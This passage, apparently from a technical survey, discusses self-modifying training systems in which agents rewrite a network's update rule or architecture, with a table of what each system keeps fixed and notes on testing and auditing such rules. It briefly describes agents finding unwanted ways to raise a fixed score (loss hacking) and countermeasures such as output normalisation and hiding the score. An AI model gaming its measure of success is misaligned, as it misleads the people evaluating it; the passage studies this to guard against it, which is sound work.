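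In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), by the company doubleAI, an agent may change a network's data, objective, update rule and architecture during training. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the network being trained. It wrote a new layer that reads its own internal states, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64 to 71 per cent. The new layer changed the model's architecture but not the rule that trains it.

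### What stays fixed

Every one of these systems keeps something that it cannot rewrite.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying policy | the policy, including how it changes itself | the success-story test and the reward |
| Gödel machine | all of its software | the hardware, and the initial axioms until a proof justifies changing them |
| Self-referential matrix | every entry of the matrix | the update formula, and the gradient descent that finds $W_0$ |
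| Fitness monotonic execution | the network and its way of changing itself | the measure of performance and the rule for sharing out running time |
| Self-trained optimizer | the next optimizer's weights | the current optimizer, the tasks and the way of estimating meta-gradients |
| HOPE | the memories, learning rate and retention | the number of levels and how often each updates |
| OPAL | the update rule and the measurements | the agent's weights and its starting prompt |
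| RSI-Opt | also the prompt, playbook and code library | the agents' weights, the second agent's instructions and the scoring |

In nearly all of this work the measure of success is fixed, and a capable agent may find ways to improve its score that nobody wanted. In their test with wrong labels, Bai and colleagues made the classifier normalise its outputs to prevent what they call loss hacking, presumably because rescaling the outputs can lower the loss without making any prediction more accurate. Lu, Sun and Lin hid the final score from the agent during each run.

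### Testing a rule that does not exist yet

Before a run begins, a team that adopts Adam, Lion or Celo2 can test the exact rule it will use. With OPAL, the rule used at step 50,000 does not exist yet, so the team can only test the procedure that will write it, which consists of the agent, the prompt and the two programs.

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in a hundred fails, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. If each run cost as much as Bai and colleagues' larger image generator, the total would be about $154,000. A frozen rule needs just as many runs, but everyone who uses it adds to the same evidence. An agent's record may stop being relevant when its developer replaces the model, as the differences between Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 show.

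A rule that rewrites itself is also harder to audit. When Luo reset Disco103's memory, he could attribute the effect to the memory because the rule's weights stayed the same. If a rule rewrites itself, any intervention also changes the later rewrites, and its direct effect is hard to separate from the effect of those changes. The statistical bounds from the previous sections still apply if we treat the whole procedure as the rule, but we must then sample whole runs of it.

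An agent leaves better records than a learned optimizer, because its rule at any moment is ordinary code and it writes down a reason for each edit. But the reasons may be wrong, and if the agent makes 20 edits during a run, the loss curve doesn't show which of them helped. The usual protection can also miss bad edits. Lu, Sun and Lin's software tries new code for a short period and restores the old version if the new code crashes, but a harmful rule that runs without errors stays in place until the agent removes it.

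A team could let an agent write a rule in one run, then freeze the code and test it properly before using it again. This would lose almost nothing on familiar tasks, according to Lu, Sun and Lin's replays, but it could lose a great deal on unfamiliar ones. When their agent trained a network to solve the Burgers equation, a standard problem in fluid dynamics, the final error was 0.0015 with all edits allowed and 0.055 with the first edit frozen, which was worse than the original recipe's 0.041.
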